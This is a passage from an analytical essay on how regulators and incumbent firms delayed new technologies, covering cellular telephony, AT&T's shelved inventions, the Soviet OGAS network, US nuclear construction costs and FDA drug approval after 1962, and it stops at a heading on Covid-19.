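Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimated how much consumer surplus was lost. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that customers would pay for a service and what they do pay, added up over all customers. To estimate it, Hausman compared prices and subscriber numbers in the 30 largest American metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993. He found that a 10 per cent higher price went with about 5 per cent fewer subscribers, a price elasticity of about −0.51.

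If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the consumer surplus equals total spending divided by twice the absolute value of the elasticity. Americans were spending about $24 billion a year on cellular service, so the surplus was 24/(2 × 0.51), or roughly $24 billion a year. Hausman treats this as a lower bound, because some customers would probably pay far more than a straight line implies. His preferred demand curve gives about $50 billion.

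He then estimated what consumers would have gained in 1983 if the service had already been running for ten years. Assuming that it would have cost 50 per cent more than in 1994, he got $33.5 billion for that year, in 1994 dollars. When he also assumed half the demand, he got $16.7 billion. He put the loss from the whole delay at close to $100 billion.

In an earlier estimate, Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley (1991) calculated that if the FCC had gone straight from its 1970 decision to licensing, it could have granted licences in 1972 and companies could have opened in 1973. They valued the loss from the ten-year delay at about $85 billion.

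Both totals assume a ten-year delay, so neither is evidence that it lasted that long. Hausman gives a range of seven to ten years at one point. The economist Ariel Pakes, who commented on his paper, objected that the method depends on what customers would do at prices nobody has observed, though he found the lower bound believable. Gregory Rosston, then an economist at the FCC, pointed out that a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so phones would have been even more expensive in the 1970s. He also noted that a faster decision would probably have produced a monopoly, since that was the FCC's plan in 1974 and 1975.

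The early growth of the actual service is another reason for doubt. Davis reports that it had one million subscribers in 1987, about four years after launch. A service started in 1973 with worse electronics would probably have grown no faster, but even in his most cautious case, Hausman assumes that demand for it by 1983 would have been half that of 1994, or roughly 12 million subscribers. The true loss was probably well below $100 billion, though still large.

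The handset prices also help to explain how Kurzweil could miss this. The dispute held back only a product that used chips. Chips themselves kept getting cheaper throughout, so a graph of computing power per dollar does not show the delay.

### AT&T without a regulator's help

AT&T wanted the new technology in the mobile phone dispute, but in other cases it held technology back. In 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a telephone answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (Saunders and Levine, 2004) summarises what the historian Mark Clark found in the company's records. The machine worked well in tests, but managers decided not to sell it. They feared that people would use the telephone less if calls might be recorded, because businessmen would negotiate less freely and callers would avoid illegal or immoral subjects. According to *Communications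 of the ACM*, the work came to light only when Clark found Hickman's notebook in the archives.

This did little to slow the development of magnetic recording. The German company AEG showed a tape recorder in Berlin in 1935, a year after Hickman's prototype, and during the Second World War the American government paid two other firms to develop magnetic recorders for the military. But ordinary telephone users had to wait until 1953, when the first answering machines with magnetic recording went on sale in the United States.

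AT&T's terms of service forbade customers to attach equipment it had not supplied, which let it delay new devices. It applied the rule even to the Hush-a-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that others in the room could not overhear. The maker complained to the FCC in 1948. The FCC ruled for AT&T in 1955, but a federal appeals court overturned the decision the next year, holding that subscribers may use their telephones in ways that help them and do not harm the public.

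AT&T read that decision narrowly. Thomas Carter sold a device called the Carterfone, which let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone. The telephone handset sat in a cradle that passed sound to and from it without an electrical connection. AT&T threatened to cut off customers who used the device, and Carter sued in 1965. The court sent the matter to the FCC, which ruled in 1968 that the ban on outside equipment was unlawful. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from the telephone company before connecting their own equipment. The FCC replaced this requirement with a system of approved equipment in 1975, and the courts let that stand in 1977. Customers thus got the general right to plug in their own equipment almost thirty years after the Hush-a-Phone complaint.

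The most consequential invention was packet switching, which the internet runs on. It cuts a message into small blocks, sends each by whatever route is free, and reassembles them at the other end. Paul Baran developed it in the early 1960s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, so that communications could survive a nuclear attack. He later recalled an AT&T executive telling him that it could not possibly work, and that if it did, the company would not help to create its own competitor.

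AT&T was only partly to blame for the delay. As Janet Abbate recounts in *Inventing the Internet* (1999), the Air Force was willing to build the network without AT&T, but the Pentagon would have given the job to an agency that Baran thought was not up to it, so he advised against going ahead. After a delay of perhaps four years, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, connected the first computers of its own packet network, the ARPANET, in October 1969, on lines leased from AT&T.

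Regulators sometimes obstructed AT&T, as AT&T obstructed others. In 1981 AT&T asked the FCC for permission to offer voice messaging, which did much the same job as Hickman's machine. The FCC refused because it feared that AT&T would subsidise the service from its telephone monopoly, and the court order that broke up AT&T then imposed its own ban. Hausman estimates that voice messaging arrived five to seven years late.

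### Why a monopolist may shelve an invention

Saunders and Levine describe the main reason, which economists call the replacement effect. A new product from a dominant firm takes customers from the product the firm already sells.

Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, and a new device would raise this to 110 but cost 15 a year to develop and introduce. The firm would lose 5 a year, so it shelves the device. A newcomer that earns nothing, and could earn 40 from the same device, would go ahead. The monopolist is also more likely to wait if the invention would make its expensive equipment useless.

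This reasoning holds only while the newcomer stays out. If the newcomer's arrival would cut the monopolist's earnings from 100 to 60, the monopolist does better to introduce the device itself and earn 110 − 15 = 95. Saunders and Levine give the example of fluorescent lamps. The basic technology was widely known in the 1920s, but General Electric and Westinghouse did not sell the lamps until 1938, when a new competitor, Sylvania, threatened to take the lead. A firm can therefore safely shelve an invention only if it can also keep competitors out of the market, through patents or, in AT&T's case, its rule against attachments.

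The model assumes that managers know what is good for their firm, which is doubtful here. Answering machines let callers complete calls that would otherwise have failed, so they may well have increased the use of telephones. Around the time of its break-up, AT&T predicted that there would be about one million cellular subscribers in 1999, but there were already 42 million at the end of 1996. Clark attributed the decision on magnetic recording to the company's culture. In practice, it is hard to distinguish a firm that is protecting its profits from one that has misjudged a new product, and either can cause a delay.

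### The Soviet network that ministries would not build

Unlike AT&T, which had no serious competitor at home, the Soviet Union had a very serious one abroad. If Vinge's argument from competition is right, the Soviet Union should have adopted any technology that promised an economic or military advantage. Its attempt to build a civilian computer network, which Benjamin Peters recounts in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), is a good test of that prediction.

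Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, proposed the network in the early 1960s. Its name, usually shortened to OGAS, meant roughly "all-state automated system for managing the economy". Factories and offices would send their figures through as many as 20,000 terminals to some 200 regional centres and one in Moscow, and planners would use the data to run the economy. Glushkov expected the network to cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and to return at least five times as much.

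The Central Statistical Administration, which collected the country's economic figures, and the state planning committee spent years disputing which of them should run such a system. News of the ARPANET then revived the leadership's interest, and the Politburo, the party's highest committee, considered the plan on 1 October 1970. Leonid Brezhnev and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, were absent. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, argued that simpler uses of computers should come first, and gave the example of a poultry farm where computers switched lights and music on and off to make hens lay more eggs. Peters reports that Garbuzov's real worry was that the statisticians would control the network and gain power at his ministry's expense. The Politburo approved computers for separate factories and ministries but postponed the network that would have connected them.

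Peters concludes that American networks emerged from well-funded cooperation between state agencies and researchers, while Soviet institutions competed with each other like unregulated businesses. This reverses the usual picture of the two systems, but it fits the evidence on both projects fairly well.

Rivalry with the United States got OGAS onto the Politburo's agenda, but it had a much stronger effect on defence. The Soviet military had been linking computers over long distances for air and missile defence since the 1950s. In defence, one ministry bore the cost and received the benefit, and falling behind could be fatal. The gains from OGAS would have gone to the whole economy, while particular ministries would have lost control of their information. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of rulers who block progress to protect their power applies here to the ministries, even though the country's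 rulers had reason to want the network.

Vinge's argument therefore holds only if someone in the lagging country can overrule the officials who would lose, and if the advantage is visible. In 1970 the ARPANET connected only about a dozen sites and had no effect on the American economy, so Garbuzov could safely ignore it. By the time a rival's lead is obvious, the country that waited may need many years to catch up.

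This evidence does not show how long the delay was, because OGAS might have failed anyway. Soviet computers and telephone lines were poor, and factory managers often sent false figures to the planners. A network would have sent those figures faster without correcting them.

### What removed the barriers, and internet telephony

In most of these cases, an outside authority or a new source of money broke the deadlock. A court overruled the FCC on the Hush-a-Phone, and Carter's lawsuit forced the FCC to confront AT&T. The military paid for magnetic recorders and the ARPANET. The FCC had to settle the mobile phone dispute itself, but Hausman thinks the FCC would have taken even longer if other countries had not opened services first. In the Soviet Union, programmers finally bypassed the ministries when central control was collapsing. In August 1990, a network called Relcom, which grew out of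 a nuclear research institute in Moscow, connected to the internet over an ordinary telephone line to Finland.

Relcom illustrates Kurzweil's point about working around institutions better than his own example, internet telephony. The Israeli company VocalTec began selling software for internet calls in 1995. The next year, American long-distance carriers asked the FCC to stop the sale of such programs, but it did not. Cheap calls spread quickly, so Kurzweil was right that they were bypassing the old rules.

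But they did so through gaps that regulators had made. The rules that followed the Carterfone decision let callers plug a modem into the telephone line. Data services were cheap partly because the FCC had exempted them in 1983 from the fees that long-distance companies paid to local ones. When a small telephone company in North Carolina blocked internet calls, the FCC made it stop in March 2005. That May, before Kurzweil's book came out, the FCC required internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary network to handle emergency calls, and in 2006 it made them pay into the fund that subsidises telephone service. Some governments closed the gap instead, such as the United Arab Emirates, which blocked Skype calls for years and so protected the income of its two licensed telephone companies.

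Internet telephony could also use existing wires. Cellular phones, however, needed frequencies that belonged to television, and the FCC could trace and fine anyone who transmitted without a licence.

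## Nuclear power in the United States

American nuclear regulators seldom refused a licence, but they kept changing their requirements while plants were being built, and electricity companies eventually stopped ordering reactors. Critics call this a regulatory ratchet, in which officials add rules after each problem and seldom remove them, so costs keep rising.

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, projected that reactors would supply 55.8 per cent of American electricity by 2000. Jeffrey Heninger cites this forecast in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (AI Impacts, 2023) and notes that the AEC had earlier expected even more. The actual share has been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. After 1978, no American company began building a reactor until 2013.

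Reactors fell short of expectations elsewhere too. A policy paper for the French institute Ifri put nuclear power's share of electricity at about a fifth in the United States, against a world average of 17 per cent. American rules can be the whole explanation only if they also held back other countries, as Heninger thinks they did.

### How the ratchet works

Some of the new rules dealt with real dangers. According to IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), designers had not considered earthquakes until a company proposed a plant at Bodega Bay, near California's San Andreas fault. But a reasonable rule could still set off an expensive chain of events:

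1. The regulator issues a new requirement. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, took over from the AEC in 1975.)
2. The requirement covers plants already under construction, so engineers redesign them and crews tear out finished work. Moving one pipe may mean strengthening a beam, while other crews wait.
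3. Construction takes longer. The shortest building time rose from four years in the late 1960s to eight in the mid-1970s.
4. The owner pays interest for longer on a plant that earns nothing.
5. Other companies see the bills and order fewer reactors.
6. Builders and suppliers get less practice, and skilled people leave, so the next plant costs more even if the rules stay the same.

Much of this expense comes from changes in the rules. Engineers can design for a strict rule from the start if it doesn't change. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse had applied for approval of its AP1000 reactor design, an NRC rule forced the company to redesign the reactor's containment building to withstand an aircraft strike. IFP reports that some people blame this change for delays at the two American sites that were building the reactor.

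AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that such rules accumulate because the public blames regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but gives them little credit for approving something that goes well and does not hold them accountable for rejecting something good.

Interest makes the delays much more expensive. Suppose a plant needs $5 billion of construction work, and the owner borrows an equal share of this at the end of each year. After *T* years at an interest rate *r*, the owner owes (5/*T*) × ((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1)/*r* billion dollars. The table also shows the amount owed if redesign adds $1 billion of work.

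| Construction work | Building time | Interest rate | Cost at opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 5 years | 8% | $5.9 billion |
| $5 billion | 10 years | 8% | $7.2 billion |
| $6 billion | 10 years | 8% | $8.7 billion |
| $6 billion | 10 years | 12% | $10.5 billion |

At 8 per cent, a fifth more work and twice the building time raise the cost by almost half. Delay is most expensive at the end, when the owner has borrowed all the money. If a licensing dispute keeps the $5.9 billion plant idle for two years after completion, it adds nearly another $1 billion. (Inflation accounted for part of the high interest rates of the 1970s, so the real burden then was smaller than the last row suggests.)

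### What the cost studies found

Researchers usually compare plants by their overnight cost per kilowatt (kW) of capacity. The overnight cost is what a plant would cost if builders could finish it in one night and pay no interest. The per-kW figures below are in 2010 dollars.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) has the broadest collection of these costs, covering 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 per cent of all reactors ever built. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke summarises the American figures. Overnight costs rose from about $1,000 per kW in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979. Plants under construction at the time had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as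 long to build.

This comparison probably overstates the effect of the accident, because a plant that was already in trouble was more likely to be unfinished in 1979. Costs had also been rising for a decade. Using the same data, the Cato Institute reports that costs rose by 190 per cent among the 48 reactors begun in 1967 or later and finished before the accident.

In South Korea, costs fell instead. Its first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kW, and two begun in 1997 cost $1,690, though later ones cost slightly more. One state-owned company repeatedly built the same basic design. Lovering and her co-authors concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

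Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, used their data to calculate learning rates, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total capacity built doubles. If cost is proportional to *x*^*b*, where *x* is that capacity, the learning rate is 1 − 2^*b*. At a rate of 23 per cent, a cost of 100 falls to 77 after one doubling and about 59 after two. A negative rate means that costs rise.

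Lang found that the cost of American reactors fell by 23 per cent with each doubling of cumulative capacity until the late 1960s, then rose by 94 per cent with each doubling. In South Korea, costs fell by 33 per cent per doubling from 1972. He calculated that if the early American trend had continued, a reactor would have cost $349 per kW in 2015 instead of about $3,900.

That projection is hard to believe because it would make a reactor cost about a third as much as an ordinary gas-fired plant, which needs far less concrete and steel. Lang suggests that public concern about safety and the official response to it were a likely root cause of the reversal, but he did not test this. His turning point can fit the ratchet even though most of the new guides came after 1971, because he dates each reactor by the start of construction. A plant begun in 1968 would usually have been half built when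 the new rules arrived.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler argued in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"* (2016) that the early American reactors were too small, or sold on terms too unusual, to reveal much about later ones. They also objected that the Korean data came from the country's nuclear utility without an independent audit, that the official French figures omitted large expenses, and that overnight costs leave out the cost of delays.

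They are right about the early reactors, so the initial fall in American costs is doubtful, but the later rise does not depend on those reactors. The Korean costs have not been audited, but if they had really tripled from $3,500, the utility would have had to understate the cost of the 1997 reactors by a factor of about six. Smaller errors are quite possible, but they would not remove the contrast with the United States.

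### How much of the rise came from safety rules

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed attempt to separate the causes, in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. They estimated a learning rate of −115 per cent from 107 American plants. To check whether new designs had raised costs, they looked separately at the four most commonly built standard designs. Costs rose within all four, and in three the first plant was the cheapest.

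They then divided the cost of one standard design into 61 items and compared the costs in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase. A government database from 1988 lists new safety rules as a cause of the rise in these costs, along with companies' reactions to the rules, rework, too little time between design and construction, and low morale. The 72 per cent therefore includes more than the effect of regulation.

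The team then examined the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety inspections and similar interference with the work accounted for about 30 per cent of the increase, as did changes in design and engineering. Most of the rest came from a decline in workers' performance that no rule had directly required.

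IFP uses this result to claim that regulation caused at least 30 per cent of the rise in the cost of whole plants between 1976 and 1988. But the calculation covers a different period and only the containment building, which made up 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant. For that building, 30 per cent could be too low, because safety rules also prompted some of the changes that the team counted as engineering.

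Falling productivity is just as hard to separate from regulation. Between 1976 and 1987, the steel that workers installed per hour in containment buildings fell by 40 per cent, and the concrete by 50 per cent. Productivity fell across the construction industry, but five to six times as fast at nuclear sites. IFP cites a 1980 survey in which workers lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 to overcrowding and poor coordination between crews, and nearly 6 to redoing work. Failing to get tools to a crew is poor management, but managing a site is much harder when the plans change every week.

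IFP cites another 1980 study, which estimated that regulation raised the cost of a plant by 176 per cent between the late 1960s and 1976. If that is roughly right, regulation nearly tripled costs before the Three Mile Island accident. But AI Impacts' claim that safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold is not well supported, and it attributes almost the entire rise to one cause.

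### Other explanations

Many companies stopped ordering reactors because they no longer needed the electricity. American consumption had grown by about 7 per cent a year before the oil crisis of 1973, but growth then slowed sharply. If the AEC expected the old growth to continue, it expected output to rise about sixfold by 2000, and reactors would have needed to supply about two-thirds of the increase to reach the forecast share of 56 per cent. Output only doubled. If reactors had supplied two-thirds of that smaller increase, on top of the 4 or 5 per cent of output they supplied in 1973, their share would have been about 36 per cent. By this rough calculation, slow growth explains more than half of the gap between the forecast and the actual share of 20 per cent. The effect would be smaller if the AEC assumed slower growth, and cheap reactors could have replaced old coal plants even without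 growth.

The timing of the cancellations also points to demand. Koomey and colleagues note that 40 per cent of them came before Three Mile Island. That rules out the accident as the main cause, but not the regulations of the early 1970s. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of Congress, treated weak demand, costs, regulation and public opposition as joint causes in *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984). The report's cover showed a plant in Washington state that its owners had postponed indefinitely when it was 60 per cent complete, after spending $2.1 billion.

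High interest rates and cheap coal or gas made reactors a worse investment. But they cannot explain why overnight costs rose, because overnight costs leave out interest and do not depend on the price of rival fuels.

Poor management can explain part of it. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority and Duke Power designed and built their own plants, while most other utilities relied on outside contractors. Some plants did well even after 1979. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, St. Lucie-2 in Florida took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kW, about three times the 1960s level but less than a third of the cost of the most expensive plants. One plant is not conclusive evidence, but it suggests that a well-run project under the new rules might have cost about three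 times as much as before, and that the much larger increases also required bad management or bad luck.

Reactors may also have become more expensive because they became larger and more complicated. Pielke attributes this view to Grubler, a critic of the Korean data, and reports the reply that Japan and South Korea avoided the problem by making small changes to stable designs. Safety rules caused some of the added complexity, so this explanation partly overlaps with the ratchet.

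The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* accuses progressive supporters of nuclear power of denying the effect of regulation because admitting it would oblige them to support reform. The institute also has a stake in the argument, since it campaigns for nuclear power and employed two of the three people who compiled the international cost data.

The evidence suggests that new and changing rules were probably the largest cause of the rise in American construction costs. Weak demand may have done as much as the rules to stop orders for new reactors. If the rules had not kept tightening, the United States would probably have built many more reactors, but it might still have fallen well short of the Atomic Energy Commission's forecast.

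### Did American rules slow reactor research elsewhere?

Heninger thinks the ratchet also slowed research in other countries. He argues that most innovation in an industry happens in a few places, and that if regulation crushes one of them, the work does not usually move abroad. Copying a finished technology is much easier than continuing that work elsewhere. If he is right, Vinge's argument that a ban only leaves an advance to others is much weaker for new technologies than for existing ones.

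His evidence is that countries building reactors still use designs from before 1970, and he gives two Chinese examples. HTR-PM, which uses ball-shaped fuel and began producing power in 2021, follows a German reactor that operated from 1967 to 1988. TMSR-LF1, a small experimental molten-salt reactor, follows one that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969.

These examples do not support his explanation very well. The AEC cut off funding for the Oak Ridge work in the early 1970s, largely because it preferred another type of reactor. This was a budget decision, made before the NRC existed. German regulators oversaw the German reactor. China began its own molten-salt programme in 2011 and started the reactor in 2023, 54 years after the one at Oak Ridge shut down. As Heninger's theory predicts, nobody took over when the leader stopped, but the ratchet did not cause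 the leader to stop.

The age of a basic design is also a poor measure of progress. Westinghouse developed the AP1000 under American rules, decades after 1970. The reactor can cool itself in an emergency without pumps. The first one opened in China in 2018, about five years before the first in the United States. In that case, American institutions delayed the design's use at home more than its development.

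Lang gives some support to Heninger's claim. He found that costs began to rise in other countries a few years after they did in the United States, and suspected American influence. Fewer American plants also meant less experience for everyone to learn from. But this did not prevent China from building cheaply later. Pielke reports a 2025 study of China's 58 operating reactors, which found that costs fell from about $5,180 per kW for a plant begun in 1987 to about $1,300 for the newest. Chinese manufacturers had gradually replaced foreign suppliers, at about half the price. Eash-Gates and colleagues point out that independent checks of Chinese costs are scarce, but the growth in output is not in doubt. China's nuclear generation has increased by almost 800 per cent in two decades, while America's has stayed level.

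### Does high demand loosen a ratchet?

In September 2007 the NRC received its first application for a new reactor in almost three decades, and over the following year it received 16 applications for 24 reactors. In *Prospects for Nuclear Power* (2011), Lucas Davis, an energy economist at Berkeley, explained the surge in applications: natural gas had never been so expensive in real terms, Congress had approved new subsidies, and many people expected limits on carbon emissions.

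Only two of the 24 reactors have opened, both at Vogtle in Georgia. The owners of another two, at the VC Summer site in South Carolina, spent $9 billion before abandoning them in 2017. The NRC licensed several more, but nobody built them because fracking had made gas cheap. High demand brought applications, but it did not stop the NRC from adding the aircraft rule in 2009, and demand faded before the industry had regained its skills.

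The current attempt at reform goes further. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which passed the Senate 88 to 2, required the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power as well as its risks. It also set a 25-month limit for decisions on proven designs at existing nuclear sites, and led the NRC to roughly halve the hourly fees it charges developers of advanced reactors.

President Donald Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power in May 2025. They called for quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050 and having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. One of them ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation standards and finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. It also told the NRC to set strict limits on when it can demand design changes after construction has begun. That directly addresses the second step of the ratchet, although a president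 can reverse an order more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

The NRC has already moved faster in some cases. In the spring of 2026 it finished a separate set of licensing rules for new types of reactor, well before Congress's 2027 deadline. In March 2026 it approved construction of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, about two years after the company applied.

Much of the new demand has come from AI. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Google made a similar deal in October 2025 for a closed reactor in Iowa. In January 2026 Meta announced agreements with three companies for up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035, about as much as six large reactors produce. These agreements only partly test the ratchet, because a restarted reactor needs repairs and inspections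 but no new construction, and several of the new designs have never run commercially.

Demand from AI is only one reason for the reforms, and many supporters of the ADVANCE Act cared more about the climate or about competition with Russia and China. But both episodes suggest that high demand makes politicians and regulators more willing to speed up approvals. There is not yet evidence that they will resist adding rules after the next accident, when voters will be frightened and the regulator will again expect to be blamed.

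Faster approval would also leave most of the delay in place. Vogtle's owners waited almost four years for their licence, and then took more than ten years to build the first reactor. An 18-month limit would have saved them less than two and a half years. They lost far more time to missing skills, late parts and faulty work after 30 years without practice. According to a government report cited by Pielke, the second reactor at Vogtle went more smoothly and cost less than the first, and it would take orders for at least five to ten identical reactors to rebuild suppliers and bring costs down. A technology company that needs power within three years cannot wait for that, and can buy gas turbines instead.

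## Approval of new medicines

In the United States, nobody may sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Economists have argued for fifty years about how much this slows innovation. They have unusually good evidence, because Congress began to require much stronger proof through a single law in 1962, while Britain did not require similar proof until 1971. The case will still matter once very capable AI exists, because someone will still have to test its medicines on people.

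### What the 1962 law added

A 1938 law required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. If the FDA did not object within a fixed period of at most 180 days, the company could start selling the drug. From 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on companies that charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. His proposals made little progress until Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law, but some doctors had received it for experimental use.

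Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. They made three main changes:

- A company had to prove that a drug was effective, meaning that it did what the company claimed, as well as safe.
- The FDA no longer faced a deadline after which its silence counted as approval.
- A company had to submit its plans before testing a drug on people, and the FDA could stop or change the tests.

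Companies now usually gather this proof in three phases. In Phase I, which takes several months, they give the drug to 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. In Phase II, they try it on up to a few hundred patients for several months to two years. In Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, usually for one to four years. The phases normally follow one another because each depends on the results of the last.

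Phase III trials are slow partly because researchers have to wait for people to fall ill. Suppose a vaccine trial needs 150 infections, and one participant in 400 catches the disease each month. The trial takes four months with 15,000 participants and two with 30,000. Asterisk's *From Warp Speed to 100 Days* notes that doubling the number of participants halves the expected length. But recruiting more participants also takes time, and they do not help if the drug itself needs years to show an effect.

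A policy paper by the AI company OpenAI puts the median clinical development time for innovative drugs at 8.3 years. Trials grew longer, from an average of 83.1 months in 2008–13 to 89.8 in 2014–18, while the FDA cut its review from 26.6 months to 9.9. (Since 1992 companies have paid the FDA fees, and it has had deadlines for its reviews.) An instant decision by the FDA would therefore save only about a tenth of the total time. Most of the delay comes from collecting evidence, though the FDA strongly influences how much is required.

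### Peltzman's estimate

Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) was the first well-known attempt to measure the harm the law had done. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with a single active ingredient that nobody has sold before. American companies introduced 41.5 of them a year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970.

To estimate how many would have appeared without the law, he assumed that companies want more drugs on the market when they expect to sell more, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. This gives the equation

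*n* = *a* + *bX* + *cP* − *kN*

Here *n* is the number of new drugs in a year, *X* and *P* measure prescriptions sold and spending on doctors about two years earlier, and *N* is the number of drugs already developed. Peltzman fitted the equation to the years 1948 to 1962 and found that *k* was about 0.67, so companies closed roughly two-thirds of the gap each year. When he put in the later figures for prescriptions and spending on doctors, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than companies introduced.

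The number of new drugs a year had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so the law could have merely coincided with a slump. Peltzman's equation accounts for nearly all of that earlier fall and predicts a recovery that did not happen. But he fitted four numbers to only 15 years of data, and anything else that changed after 1962 would show up in his result as an effect of the law.

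Fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for their new drugs would have dropped as doctors gained experience with them, but it barely did. Drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3 per cent of prescriptions in their categories after one year and the same share after four.

He estimated that the missing drugs would have been worth $300–400 million a year to consumers, and that weaker price competition cost them about $50 million. But consumers also wasted less money on drugs that did not work. He valued that saving at $100–150 million, using expert opinions and pessimistic assumptions, then cut the figure by more than half because doctors gradually abandoned such drugs anyway. He concluded that the law harmed consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on the $5 billion a year they spent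 on medicines.

The weak point in Peltzman's argument is the assumption that doctors learn from experience which drugs work. Many patients recover whatever they take, which is why researchers run controlled trials. A drug's steady market share may mean only that doctors kept making the same mistake. The 1962 law also led to a review of drugs approved since 1938, and by 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 30 per cent) ineffective. Many of these were combinations of older drugs, which Peltzman largely left out of his calculation because his data on them were poor. So he probably underestimated the law's benefits, by an amount that his method could not measure.

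### The comparison with Britain

By the mid-1970s critics were complaining of a "drug lag", in which Americans got new medicines later than people in other countries or not at all. According to a 1985 Cato Institute article, developing a drug took a couple of years before the law and most of a decade by 1976.

The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, answered that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed, and that companies everywhere were running out of easy discoveries. The economist Stanley Lebergott suggested that thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors so badly that the number of new drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing for the next couple of years".

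Schmidt's first claim doesn't fit the sales figures well. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas reported that new chemical entities introduced in 1957–61 made up 20 per cent of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced in 1967–71 made up 5.5 per cent at the end of theirs. If only worthless drugs had disappeared, new drugs' share of sales should have fallen much less than their number, but it fell slightly more.

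The other explanations are harder to test inside one country, so researchers turned to Britain. British companies worked with the same science and had the same fear of another thalidomide. From 1963 Britain reviewed the safety of drugs before sale, but it did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. Peltzman cites figures from William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, showing that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but about half as many in 1966–71.

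Grabowski and colleagues compared research productivity in the two countries, which they measured as the number of new chemical entities discovered and introduced at home per million dollars of earlier research spending.

| | 1960–61 | 1966–70 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.232 | 0.039 | About sixfold |
| Britain | 0.408 | 0.144 | About threefold |

If whatever cut productivity to a third in Britain did the same in America, then something else halved the American figure again, and the 1962 law is the obvious candidate. A more careful statistical version of this comparison gave a similar result, finding that stricter regulation multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3.

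The British figures before 1962 cover only two years, so the threefold fall is uncertain. But British companies also wanted to sell in America, so the American law probably raised their costs too, in which case the comparison understates its effect. The evidence suggests that the law roughly doubled the cost of each new drug, but it does not support Peltzman's conclusion that the law caused the entire fall in the number of new drugs.

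Higher costs also changed which companies developed new medicines. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies. An established company that can afford the trials may therefore benefit from the rules, even though they also slow it down.

### Why a regulator would rather wait

Like nuclear regulators, drug regulators expect more blame for a bad approval than for a needless delay. Journalists can photograph the people a bad drug has harmed, but when patients die waiting for a good one, they and their families usually don't know it existed.

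Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, but has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would kill 5,000 people before anyone noticed. Another year of trials would reveal the fault. On average, waiting would prevent 250 deaths from the fault (5 per cent of 5,000), but 950 people whom the drug would have saved would die (95 per cent of 1,000), so patients would be better off with approval now. But an official who expects to be blamed for deaths caused by the drug, and not for deaths caused by the delay, will ask for another year. President John F. Kennedy gave Kelsey a deserved medal for refusing to approve thalidomide, but officials are seldom honoured for approving a drug quickly.

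The bias towards delay weakens when the people waiting for a drug can organise. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters, and in 1992 the agency created a faster route for drugs against serious diseases. In 2021 it approved an Alzheimer's drug, Aduhelm, against the advice of its own outside experts after patients' groups had lobbied for it. The incentive to delay is therefore strongest for new kinds of treatment where the people who would benefit do not yet know it.

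### Covid-19 as evidence for both sides

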